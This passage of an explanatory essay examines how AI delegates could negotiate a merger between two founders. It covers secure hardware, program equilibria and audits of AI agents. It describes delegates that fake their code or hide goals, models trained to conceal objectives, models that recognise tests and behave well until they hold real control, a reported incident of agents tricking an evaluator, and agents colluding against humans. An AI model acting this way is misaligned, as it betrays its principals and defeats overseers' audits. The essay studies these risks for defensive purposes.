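Comparing a few outside options in this way takes little computing time, but the time rises steeply when the delegates are language models and the founders want to keep the whole negotiation secret. Duddu and He collect measurements of systems that run LLaMA-7B, a small language model, under encryption. These systems take roughly five to eight minutes per token, which is a word or part of one, so a message of 500 tokens would take at least 40 hours. According to Duddu and He, cryptographic methods for such models, including zero-knowledge proofs, reportedly take hundreds of seconds per token. Secure hardware slows a model by less than 7%.

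Stephenson and colleagues therefore rely on hardware for their "NDAI agreements", a play on NDA (non-disclosure agreement). They start from an inventor who can't interest an investor without describing her invention, but who may get nothing once the investor knows it. They propose that both send AI agents into secure hardware, where the inventor's agent reveals everything and the investor's agent evaluates it. If the agents agree on a price, the hardware releases the invention and the payment together. Otherwise, it deletes the conversation. If the invention is worth 100 with the investor's help and 40 without it, the agents split the surplus of 60 evenly, so the investor pays 70 and keeps 30.

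With such deletion, Ben would no longer keep Ana's secrets if their talks failed. But if a secret is valuable enough, the hardware's operators have a reason to steal it. Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret between several providers. Suppose three of them would have to collude, and each runs an independent 50% risk of detection. All three escape only one time in eight, and each would get a third of the value, so they would expect to lose by stealing a secret worth less than 21 times the penalty each of them faces. But TEE.fail worked on both Intel and AMD chips, which suggests that different providers may not be independent.

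Delegates also have to recognize when they are safe. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, gave ten language models the role of an inventor's agent and scored how much they disclosed from 0 to 1. The average was 0.30 when the models were told they were not in secure hardware and 0.45 when told they were. A passed attestation raised the average only to 0.47, because seven models disclosed more and three disclosed less. A failed attestation reduced it to 0.09, and every model disclosed less. None of the models was in secure hardware, and a model may withhold information for reasons other than distrust. But if delegates behave like this, founders could pay for protection and gain little from it. In an earlier test with the strategy game Diplomacy, the option of NDAI-style negotiation led to fewer and weaker alliances.

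*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a language model as the mediator. The parties agree on the model, its instructions, and what may go in and come out. For Yao's millionaires, the model receives two numbers and can only answer "first" or "second". It must keep no memory of what it reads. Such a mediator could read pages of instructions from Ana and Ben that nobody could turn into a formula, and choose from a short list of weights. But the guarantee would depend on the model's competence and good behaviour, whereas cryptography offers a mathematical proof. Shumailov and colleagues note that if the model is public, an adversary can search in advance for inputs that trick it.

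Duddu and He built such a system and tested it with three small models. Without special defences, hostile questions extracted secrets in 49% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the task, even though the hardware leaked nothing. Additional training and a second model that checked each answer reduced this to 5% or less, including for indirect questions. However, these rates count only secrets that detection software had identified beforehand. At 5% per question, someone who asked 20 independent questions would have about a 64% chance of extracting a secret.

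*Scaling Trust* (2026), a programme thesis from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), recommends secure hardware for low-stakes dealings between AI agents. It reserves cryptography for high-stakes dealings that need little computation or can tolerate delay. By that standard, Ana and Ben should compute their weights with cryptography and use hardware for less important conversations. *Scaling Trust* also warns that agents skilled in cryptography might collude against humans.

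As part of its nearly £50 million *Scaling Trust* programme, ARIA plans to open an Arena in the UK in early 2027, where AI agents will run organizations in a small economy while rival teams earn rewards for finding their weaknesses. ARIA's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* describes an exploratory project in which agents negotiated contracts and enforced them as programs on a blockchain. Such a program could hold both founders' resources before the result of a draw is known, so the loser couldn't back out.

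### What stays secret after the merger

A fact that affects only the terms can remain private permanently. The joint agent doesn't need to know what Ana's outside option was, who offered it to her, or how little she would have accepted. If the delegates delete their records, Ben will only ever know what he can infer from the terms. The protocol could even withhold the weights, if Ana and Ben agreed in advance to accept any that left both of them better off. But Ben could later estimate the weights from how the joint agent divides its resources.

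Facts that the joint agent acts on are harder to hide. Suppose Ben thinks there is a 10% chance that Ana is seriously ill. The joint agent pays for a specialist in 90% of the cases where she is ill and 5% of those where she isn't. When Ben sees the payment, the probability that she is ill rises to

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 2/3.

The joint agent could prevent this by paying for a specialist whether or not she was ill, much as Duddu and He make every answer take the same time so that nobody can learn anything from the timing. But this would waste money in most cases, and the more facts the joint agent had to hide, the less it could use them.

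Some secrets only need to last until the merger takes effect. Ana wanted to hide whether she would expand north or south because Ben might buy the land first. He can't do that after handing over his resources, so the joint agent can then use her plan openly. A security flaw in her delegate no longer matters once the delegate has shut down. But she may want to hide her illness from Ben even when he can no longer use it against her. To keep it private, she would probably have to pay for her treatment with resources she leaves out of the merger.

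## Checking the other agent's real objectives

Cryptography can hide Ana's secrets and prove facts that somebody has signed, but it can't tell her what Ben's delegate wants. Suppose the two sides have agreed to merge on equal terms, so that she expects 50 units instead of 40. If Ben's delegate is honest, she gains 10. If it is only pretending, and takes everything for Ben once she has handed over her resources, she loses 40. If r is the probability that it is dishonest, merging gives her an expected gain of

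(1 − r) × 10 − r × 40 = 10 − 50r,

so she should refuse if she puts the risk above 20%.

To reduce the risk, Ana's delegate has to verify that Ben's delegate runs the code or network weights it displays, and that an agent with this code or these weights pursues the goal Ben's delegate has declared. Game theorists and logicians have mostly studied agents that display their true code, and their results give an idea of what such agents could achieve.

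### Programs that read each other

In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses a move. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. In an ordinary one-off prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect. But suppose both submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Both programs then cooperate, and if either player submitted a different program, the other player's program would defect.

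Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this program CliqueBot and point out how fragile it is. If two programmers write it in slightly different ways, their programs defect against each other. Delegates from different developers would never have identical code, so Barasz and colleagues designed programs that respond to what the other program does. Their FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. One might expect two FairBots to get stuck, each waiting for a proof about the other, but they cooperate:

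1. Let S be the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If there is a proof of S, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, and will therefore cooperate itself.
2. This follows from the programs' code, so the system of logic that the FairBots use can prove "if S is provable, then S is true".
3. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, states that whenever such a system can prove this about a statement, it can prove the statement itself.
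4. There is therefore a proof of S. Both FairBots find it and cooperate.

As long as its logic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. But it cooperates with programs that always cooperate, even though it could safely exploit them, which Barasz and colleagues count as a flaw. Their PrudentBot also requires a proof that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but not with programs that always cooperate.

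FairBot may search for a proof forever, which no real program can do. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) contains a version of Löb's theorem for limited searches. It implies that two FairBots that only consider proofs up to a certain length still cooperate if the limit is high enough.

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, compare two kinds of program that each run a limited search for proofs about what the other will do. The cautious kind defects unless it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate. The trusting kind cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. Two cautious programs cooperate with each other, and two trusting ones defect, because in each case a proof of the outcome helps to bring it about. Critch and colleagues therefore suggest that institutions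 should adopt the cautious policy before they open themselves to inspection. When they asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two cautious programs would do, around 95% wrongly guessed that they would defect.

Earlier researchers could not prove what happens when a cautious program meets a trusting one. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settled the question for one system of logic. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout the cautious program turns it into the trusting one. Because the logic treats the two words alike, the programs must make opposite choices. The cautious program never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and the trusting program cooperates. A delegate that trusts others by default can therefore lose to one that requires proof, even if both have read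 each other's code correctly.

Two delegates that could prove such things about each other would also have less need to merge, since they could already avoid prisoner's dilemmas. But they would have to find a new proof for each new kind of dealing, whereas founders who merge have to establish trust only once.

### Fake code

All these results assume that each program reads a true copy of the other's code. Critch and colleagues make this part of their definition of a program. The usual objection is that an agent can display code other than the code it runs. Ben's delegate could show Ana's delegate a program that serves both principals while running one that serves only Ben. Greater intelligence doesn't obviously help, because it would make agents better at both faking code and spotting fakes.

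Duclaux and colleagues examine how much cooperation is possible when programs have only partial information about each other. They say that a player has undetectable deviations if it can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other player but takes any action the first player wants. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, program equilibria without randomization lead only to outcomes that were already equilibria of the ordinary game, so both players defect in a prisoner's dilemma. If Ana's program cooperated based on what it saw, Ben could switch to a program that looks the same but defects, and still receive her cooperation. So the amount of code Ben's delegate displays doesn't matter unless the displayed part constrains what the delegate does.

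Attestation by secure hardware can show Ana that the displayed program is running, but not that it controls Ben's assets. Ben could run a different program on another machine that has access to the same accounts. The delegates could prevent this by moving the only keys to the accounts into the sealed part of the chip, so that only the verified program can spend the money. This works better for digital assets than for land or factories, which people can seize without a key.

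### Language models that read code

The simple methods in these papers would be far too slow at finding formal proofs about a whole delegate, so a delegate would probably read code more as a programmer does. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models can do this. For each of 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a model predicted from the code whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

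The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right for 88% of the programs after the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and for 84% when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. The models were less accurate on programs that made random choices. Newer models would probably score higher, but the task is much easier than Ana's because the programs were short and none were written to mislead a reader. A program that passes this test might also still defect in the eleventh round.

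In a further experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played against each other and could read each other's code. Some copies were told to cooperate without deceiving anyone, some to maximize their own score, and some to use deception when it helped them. Before each new game, they could study the opponent's previous program and rewrite their own. Only the deceptive agents regularly wrote code designed to mislead the opponent, but they did not score much better than their opponents. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated competition among the three types in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid, the agents told to maximize their own score took over.

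The agents read each other's programs most in the first game and afterwards relied more on how the opponent had played. Ana's delegate can't rely on experience in the same way, because the founders merge only once. The experiment also guaranteed that the displayed programs were the real ones. They were written in Python, which people can read, whereas the objectives of a language model delegate are spread over billions of numerical weights.

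### Why nobody can always read a goal

Someone with perfect access to a program may still be unable to work out what it will do. Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, covers any property of a program's behaviour, rather than of its code, that some programs have and others lack. It states that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has that property.

No procedure can determine, for every possible delegate, whether it will ever steal. For any program P, someone could write a delegate that serves its principals faithfully while running P in the background, and steals everything if P ever finishes. This delegate will steal only if P finishes, so a procedure that could always predict theft could also determine whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

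The theorem is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because it only rules out a method that works for all programs. Ana has to check just one, and she can refuse to merge if she can't verify it. FairBot similarly defects whenever it finds no proof. Critch and colleagues note that their cautious programs therefore reward only opponents whose code is easy to analyse, which gives Ben a reason to choose a delegate that others can check. The theorem also assumes that a program may run forever. If a delegate has a fixed amount of memory and a time limit, someone could in principle test it on every possible input, though there would be far too many to try in practice.

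Watching what a delegate does is easier than analysing its code, but behaviour reflects beliefs as well as goals. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt on inferring an agent's beliefs. Suppose, for example, that Ben's delegate chooses between two drugs for a patient. Each drug works on a different illness, and the patient has one of the two. Testers vary the probability of the first illness and find that the delegate switches to the first drug once that probability passes 25%. At the switching point both drugs must look equally good to it, so

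0.25 × value of the first drug when it fits = 0.75 × value of the second drug when it fits.

If the testers know that the delegate cares equally about both illnesses, they can infer that it considers the first drug three times as likely to work. Richens and Everitt generalize this inference, and show that if an agent does well under enough changes to its surroundings, its behaviour reveals an accurate model of them. But they assume that the agent's goal is known. If it isn't, the same choices could mean that the delegate thinks both drugs work equally well and cares three times as much about curing the first illness. Levine concludes that behaviour alone can't reveal goals and beliefs together, because many combinations of the two lead to the same choices.

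Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that nobody can recover an agent's reward function (a numerical statement of its goals) from its behaviour without assumptions about how rational it is. Suppose Ben's delegate always does what is best for Ben. It may be a rational agent that wants to help him, an agent that wants to harm him but always picks the worst means, or an agent with no goals that follows a fixed rule. All three behave identically in every situation. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, because the other two explanations are about as simple as the first.

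If Ana only wanted to predict Ben's delegate, she wouldn't need to know which explanation is true. But a merger moves the goals from the original agent to a new one that plans competently. If the founders wrongly recorded the goal as harming Ben, the joint agent would harm him. The founders therefore need other evidence, such as what Ben says he wants, how his delegate was trained, or what they can find inside it.

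### How well audits work

Researchers test methods for finding hidden goals by planting one in a language model and asking auditors to discover it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were graded, and to conceal that this was its objective. Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it. The successful teams had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it questions.

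Human teams are expensive, and they can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an AI investigator on a larger set of models. The models are copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a freely available language model, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours. One behaviour is subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another is giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, which makes 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

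The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation alone and in 58% using the best tool. In that tool, another model writes the openings of many texts, and the target model continues them outside its usual role as an assistant. A similar tool makes the target write the user's messages instead of its own. With this tool, the model that flatters Anthropic's staff invented users who said they worked there, which led the investigator to the hidden behaviour in almost every attempt on some versions of the model.

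Tools that read or alter a network's internal activity gave the investigator limited help. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised its average success rate from 40% to 47%. On models whose training had explicitly penalized confessions, it did slightly worse with these tools than with conversation alone. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator often failed to use good evidence or followed false leads. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded in 51% of its attempts on the easiest group of models and 22% on the hardest. For the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

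These results weaken the assumption that two AIs with access to each other's weights can read each other's goals. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model, and a more capable one would probably do better. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that develop on their own. Because every model in the set is hiding something, the results also don't show how often an auditor would wrongly accuse an honest model. This could happen, since one tool meant to make models more honest often led them to admit to faults they did not have.

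### Models that notice they are being tested

Questioning a delegate reveals only how it behaves when questioned. Duclaux and colleagues give such testing as an example of their theorem. If Ana sees only how Ben's delegate responds to a set of test inputs, it can behave in any way on other inputs without her noticing. Tests can deter it only if it can't tell them from real situations.

Language models can often tell when they are being tested. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues showed several models transcripts of both tests and real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. More recent systems have also acted on this knowledge. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports on a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According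 to these reports, the agents worked together to trick the evaluator, and some ended their own runs to obtain information for others.

Levine also notes that hundreds of agents adopted another AI agent's goal of hacking the site, which no human had given them. An audit before the merger might therefore find nothing wrong with a delegate that later takes on a new goal. Levine adds that the investigators relied on written records of the agents' reasoning, and that newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down.

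Ana could make her tests more realistic by using records of actual negotiations or by giving Ben's delegate real tasks with small stakes. But she is most worried about what the delegate would do if it controlled all her resources, and that situation is the hardest to imitate. A capable delegate could check whether it really had control of the resources and behave well until it did.

### What an audit is worth

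Suppose Ana thinks there is a 30% risk that Ben's delegate is dishonest. If she merges without checking, she expects 10 − 50 × 0.3 = −5, so she refuses and gains nothing. Now suppose an audit would catch 80% of dishonest delegates and never accuse an honest one, and she merges only if Ben's delegate passes. There are three possibilities:

- The delegate is honest and passes (probability 0.7), and she gains 10.
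- It is dishonest but passes (0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06), and she loses 40.
- It is dishonest and fails (0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24), and she refuses.

She expects to gain 0.7 × 10 − 0.06 × 40 = 4.6 units, so she should give up at most that much for the audit. If the delegate passes, the risk that it is dishonest falls from 30% to 0.06/0.76, or about 8%.

At this level of risk, an audit has to catch about 42% of dishonest delegates to be worth anything to Ana. The success rates in *AuditBench* measure something slightly different, but they give a sense of scale. At 58%, the audit would be worth about 2 units. At 35.5%, it would be worthless, because Ana would still refuse to merge with a delegate that passed. The 80% audit would also become worthless if half of the delegates it would have caught recognized the test and behaved well, because it would then catch only 40%.

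False alarms reduce the value of an audit. If the 80% audit wrongly rejected one honest delegate in five, it would be worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 − 2.4 = 3.2. Its value also depends on how suspicious Ana is. Without false alarms, it is worth the most, 6.4 units, when the risk is 20% and she would otherwise be indifferent between merging and refusing. If the risk is 10%, she would merge even without an audit, so the audit is worth only 3.2. Above about 56%, merging is too risky even if the delegate passes.

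If Ben's delegate is honest, Ben has a reason to share the cost, because he also gains 10 from the merger. But he has to check Ana's delegate too, so the founders need two audits to create a surplus of 20. If the audits are too expensive, the founders could lose a good merger even though both delegates are honest.

### Building the new agent together

The founders could avoid auditing each other's delegates if, as Dai proposed, they built the joint agent together and verified only that one. They could choose a design that is easy to check, and both could see all of its training data, whereas Ana would not normally see the training data for Ben's delegate. They would also no longer need to know whether Ben's delegate would be loyal after the merger, because it would have no resources and no further role. It could still misstate Ben's preferences to get better terms, but it couldn't take everything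 later. The founders would have to verify the new agent, the process that produces it and the handover.

Either founder might tamper with the process. In 1984, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described how someone could alter a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a machine can run, so that it adds a secret entrance to other programs. The altered compiler also makes the same change to any new compiler it translates, so nobody can find the change by reading the source code. If Ben's side supplies the compiler, the chips or the training software, reading the new agent's code isn't enough to protect Ana.

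The founders can guard against cheating by each building the agent separately, from the same instructions but with their own tools, and comparing the results. If the two versions are identical, a cheat would have had to corrupt both sets of tools in the same way. This is practical for ordinary software but harder for a neural network, because small differences in how machines round numbers can lead to different weights. The founders would have to specify every detail of the calculation and use a source of random numbers that neither side controls.

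Ana and Ben face a further problem if their delegates do the building. Each relies on a delegate to watch the other side, but the two delegates might have more in common with each other than with their principals. Levine warns that agents that can read each other may collude against the humans they serve. Ana therefore needs to trust her own delegate or let someone else check both delegates' work.

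Even honest builders may not get the agent they intended. Levine notes that an AI trained to maximize a reward often does not adopt that reward as its goal, especially when it is used in circumstances unlike its training. If Ana and Ben build the agent together, Ana no longer has to suspect Ben of planting a hidden goal, but training could still produce one by accident. Both would lose in that case, so they share an interest in finding the fault.

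A proof could in principle remove this risk, but Löb's theorem, which helps FairBots cooperate, makes one hard to obtain here. Suppose Ana's delegate approves the new agent only if it can prove that everything the agent will do is good, and the new agent also acts on proofs in the same system of logic. The delegate would then have to prove that whatever the new agent proves is true. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for statements it can already prove itself. It would therefore have to work out in advance everything the new agent might conclude, which is unrealistic if the new agent is meant to be more capable.

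In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) look for ways to trust an agent without predicting its actions. They start from Armstrong's observation that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They show that an agent that follows updateless decision theory has no reason to rewrite itself under certain assumptions, one of which is that its rewards depend on what it does, not on how it thinks. The results, which they describe as sketches, concern an agent's trust in its own later decisions, not trust between founders. For now, Ana's delegate could at best assign a probability to the new agent being safe, and her 20% limit still applies if she would lose everything in a failure.

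The remaining difficulty is making sure both sides hand over everything. Suppose Ana and Ben each have 40 units and merging increases whatever they contribute by a quarter, so 80 becomes 100. If Ben secretly keeps 8, the joint agent has 72 × 1.25 = 90 to divide equally. Ana gets 45 instead of 50, and Ben has 45 + 8 = 53. Even if the new agent works perfectly, it may divide the resources unfairly because it doesn't know about the 8 units Ben kept.

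Ana can't prove that Ben has nothing hidden, but the founders can give the joint agent the right to confiscate whatever it finds later. If it finds the 8 units with probability q, Ben expects 45 + 8 × (1 − q) from hiding them, which is less than the 50 he gets from honesty when q is above 37.5%. Adding a penalty, such as a lower weight for Ben, would deter him even if discovery were less likely.

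A hidden copy of Ben's delegate would be more dangerous than hidden money. It would take up little space, know how the joint agent was built, and perhaps know of weaknesses in the design. The founders can limit the damage by changing all passwords and keys during the handover and making sure the joint agent doesn't obey either old delegate. Dai's alternative, in which the existing agents rewrite themselves to share a goal, makes this problem worse because Ana would have to check that Ben's delegate had really changed. Demski and colleagues' model includes a robot that pretends to alter its own circuits with a soldering iron, and no observer could tell that it was pretending.

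## Handling goals about rank and status

Even if Ana is sure that Ben's delegate has declared his real goals, one of those goals may be to have more than she has. This is a positional goal, which means it is about standing higher than others. The founders can state it with names in place of "I", but if Ana wants to have more than Ben, no joint agent can satisfy both of them.

Economists have studied such goals mainly through the goods people compete for. Fred Hirsch (1976), in *Social Limits to Growth*, called goods positional if they are scarce by nature or social convention, or if they get worse as more people use them. An encyclopedia entry on the *positional economy* gives top jobs, desirable residential areas and front seats at the opera as examples. Economic growth can't supply these to everyone, because however productive a company becomes, only one person can be its president. Robert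 Frank, in *The Demand for Unobservable and Other Nonpositional Goods* (1985), pointed out that comparison matters more for some goods than others, since people know what cars their acquaintances drive, for example, but not what insurance they buy.

Building another opera house can relieve a shortage of opera seats, but nobody can create a second first place. If Ana, Ben and Cara rank first, second and third, their ranks add up to 6 in any order, so one of them can move up only if another moves down.

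### What rank does to the weights

Suppose Ana has a units of goods and Ben has b. Each values their own goods plus α times their lead over the other:

Ana's utility = a + α(a − b)
Ben's utility = b + α(b − a)

If α is 0, neither cares about rank. If α is 1, an extra unit for Ana is worth 2 to her: 1 for the unit itself and 1 for the change in her lead.

With equal weights, the two leads cancel, and the joint goal is (a + b)/2. The joint agent then simply maximizes total goods. If Ana's weight is w and Ben's is 1 − w, the joint goal becomes

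[w + α(2w − 1)] × a + [(1 − w) − α(2w − 1)] × b.

With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, each unit of goods counts as follows:

| α | A unit for Ana | A unit for Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | −0.2 |

At α = 2, the joint agent doesn't care whether Ben has anything. At higher values of α, it would destroy his goods even if Ana could not use them. If he had an orchard that only he could harvest, it would cut down the trees. Cutting them down would still be Pareto-optimal, because sparing them would make Ana worse off.

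Ben would never accept such an agent, so the founders have to keep the weights close to equal. When utility was the square root of the amount received and nobody cared about rank, Ana's weight could be from about 0.45 to 0.55. Suppose each founder now also cares about how far their own square root is ahead of the other's, with α = 1. A weight of 0.55 then has the same effect as 0.65 did before, and Ana gets about 78 of the 100 units instead of just under 60. Ben would refuse even a 60–40 split, because it would give him no more than his outside option and leave him behind Ana. Both founders are willing to merge only if Ana's weight is between about 0.494 and 0.506, a range about one ninth as wide as before.

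The leads also cancel only if both founders care about rank equally. If Ana has an α of 1 and Ben doesn't care about rank at all, equal weights give

0.5 × (2a − b) + 0.5 × b = a,

so the joint agent serves only Ana. A founder can therefore gain by being competitive, or by claiming to be. This gives the founders one more private fact to misrepresent when they bargain over the weights.

### Why rivals may gain more from merging

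Positional goals can also make a merger more valuable, because rivals who stay separate waste resources on outdoing each other. Frank argues in *Are Positional Externalities Different?* that such contests often hurt other people's feelings and also impose large economic costs on them. The economist Sara Solnick and the public health researcher David Hemenway give cosmetic surgery as an example in Harvard Magazine. If people mainly want to look better than others, each operation raises the standard for everyone else. Insurance that covered surgery might make everyone pay just to keep their relative position.

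Suppose Ana and Ben start with 48 units each, and each can spend 8 on a monument. A monument gives its owner status worth 12 units and lowers the other founder's status by the same amount. If only Ana builds one, she has 48 − 8 + 12 = 52 and Ben has 36. If both build, the status effects cancel and each has 40. Building leaves each founder 4 units better off whatever the other does, so both build.

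Their outside options of 40 each then result from the contest. If a joint agent has 100 units and builds no monuments, the surplus is 20. Two founders who didn't care about monuments would have 48 each on their own and would gain only 4 between them by merging. Ana and Ben have five times as much to gain because they are rivals.

Rivals may also harm each other deliberately. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes experimental games in which people make others worse off even when they lose by it themselves. This fits the formula for Ana's utility. With α = 1, giving up one unit lowers her utility by 2, so while she is separate from Ben she would do it whenever it made him lose more than two units. A joint agent with equal weights would not, because destruction only reduces the total.

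A contest can also end without a merger. Frank proposes a remedy modelled on pollution charges. Any charge above 4 on monuments would stop Ana and Ben from building them and save 16 of the 20 units, though somebody would have to enforce it. A merger might not end the contest, since Ana and Ben would still exist and could build monuments with what the joint agent gives them. The agreement would have to forbid this, or the joint agent would have to provide goods that they can't use for display. If both founders also want to outrank Cara, the joint agent inherits that goal and can pursue it with their combined resources.

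### How much people care about rank

People may have good evolutionary reasons for wanting to be ahead. Frank (2005) suggests that even in the worst famines of early human history there was some food, which went to those who had more than others. People who cared most about their relative position would have tried hardest to improve it, and so would have been more likely to survive.

In a survey published in 1998, Solnick and Hemenway tested how common such concerns are by asking 257 students and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In one, they would earn $50,000 a year and everyone else $25,000. In the other, they would earn $100,000 and everyone else $200,000. About half chose the first, giving up half their possible income to be ahead. Under the formula for Ana's utility, with income in thousands of dollars, the first world is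 worth 50 + 25α and the second 100 − 100α. Anyone who fits the formula and chose the first therefore has an α above 0.4.

How much people cared about rank depended on what was being compared. Extracts in Overcoming Bias' *Mea Culpa* show that attractiveness and intelligence were among the most positional goods in 1998, and vacation time was the least. A second survey, *Are Positional Concerns Stronger in Some Domains than in Others?* (Solnick and Hemenway, 2005), found that people cared more about rank in good things, such as restaurant meals, than in bad ones, such as dental procedures. Health and safety were among the least positional subjects. Age, gender and income made no significant difference. According to the University of Vermont, Solnick's later research suggested that Americans want to be "just ahead of the Joneses".

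Researchers have also used such choices to estimate how much rank matters. In *Standing in Others' Shoes*, participants chose which of two societies of strangers an imaginary grandchild should live in. The experiment was designed to measure the fraction of an extra unit's value that comes from relative consumption. Its linear formula is equivalent to the one for Ana, where an α of 1 corresponds to a fraction of one half and an α of 2 to two thirds.

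All these choices were hypothetical. Luttmer (2005), in *Neighbors as Negatives*, instead studied how happy people said they were. He used interviews from 1987 to 1994 in which 8,944 Americans living in couples rated their happiness from 1 to 7, and he matched their answers to average earnings in each person's area. Among people with the same income, those with higher-earning neighbours were less happy, and the effect was about as large as that of their own income.

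Taken literally, this would mean that raising everyone's income by the same proportion makes nobody happier. It would also be a problem for mergers. If Ana cared only about a − b and Ben only about b − a, their utilities would sum to zero whatever the joint agent did, so anything that helped one would hurt the other. Extra goods can make both founders better off only if they also want goods for their own sake.

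But people with rich neighbours differ from others in more than rank. Ifcher, Zarghamee and Graham (2017), in *Local neighbors as positives, regional neighbors as negatives*, examined survey answers from 456,719 Americans in 2011 and 2012. People with the same income reported higher well-being if their own postal district was richer, but lower well-being if their wider metropolitan area was richer. The researchers found support for two explanations: rich districts have better public goods, such as parks and schools, and rich metropolitan areas are more expensive. Once they took these into account, the link between neighbours' income and well-being disappeared or became positive. Some of the apparent envy of richer neighbours may therefore be an effect of higher living costs. People with low incomes in poor districts showed the opposite pattern. Like Luttmer's, the main results are correlations.

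Evidence from Norway is harder to explain by rents or schools. In 2001, tax records there became easily accessible online, so people could look up what their neighbours earned. *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being* (Perez-Truglia, 2020) uses surveys from 1985 to 2013 to estimate that this increased the gap in happiness between richer and poorer people by 29%, and the gap in life satisfaction by 21%.

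*Social status and the relationship between income rank and well-being in 109 nations* (Quispe-Torreblanca, De Neve and Brown, 2026), the largest recent study, suggests that income rank matters more to well-being than the size of the gaps between incomes. It used data from more than 90,000 people. Going from the bottom to the top of a country's income distribution was associated with a rise of 0.97 points on a 0–10 scale of life evaluation. Absolute income had no significant link with life evaluation once the researchers controlled for rank and for differences between people and countries. In 79 of 88 countries, the best-fitting model counted only how many people earn more or less than a given person, and adding the size of the gaps did not improve it enough to justify the extra complexity. The data can't show that rank causes well-being, and the link with rank was no longer significant when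 the researchers adjusted incomes for household size.

If founders care about who is ahead rather than by how much, the formula with α × lead is only an approximation. Ana would enjoy the status of a 51–49 split as much as that of an 80–20 split, so Ben need not give up much for her to be first. However, the joint agent couldn't compensate him with more of the same goods, because two extra units would put him ahead. It would have to offer something people compare less, such as free time.

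Founders should also ask whether they will care more about rank once they are richer, because the weights they agree on may have to last. Hirsch expected that positional goods would become more important as societies grew wealthier. Researchers have found evidence on both sides:

- Corazzini, Esposito and Majorano (2012), in *Reign in hell or serve in heaven?*, questioned 3,883 students in eight countries. The students saw well-being mainly in relative terms, more so in rich countries. But Corazzini and colleagues also found strong concern for absolute levels when basic needs were at stake.
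- *On relative income and life satisfaction* compares 101 countries and contradicts Hirsch, because relative income had less effect on life satisfaction in rich countries than in poor ones.

One of these studies measures how students judge well-being and the other measures how satisfied people are with their lives, so both could be right. If Hirsch's prediction held for Ana and Ben, weights that suited them at the start could later lead the joint agent to treat Ben's goods as worthless.

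### Leaving rank out of the joint goal

In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), Harsanyi argued that a utilitarian society should exclude antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice from its sum of utilities, while still counting the other preferences of people who hold them. He held that people owe each other help out of general goodwill, and goodwill towards one person can't require anyone to help that person hurt another.

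Founders who follow Harsanyi would delete the terms with α from the joint goal. If both founders have positive weights, the joint agent never has a reason to cut down Ben's orchard, and neither founder can get a larger share by claiming to be more envious.

Ana and Ben might disagree about which preferences to delete. Ana may want to win a championship without wishing Ben any harm, while Ben may resent her success. Harsanyi's list covers resentment but doesn't clearly cover ambition, and in the formula both appear as the same negative coefficient on the other person's goods.

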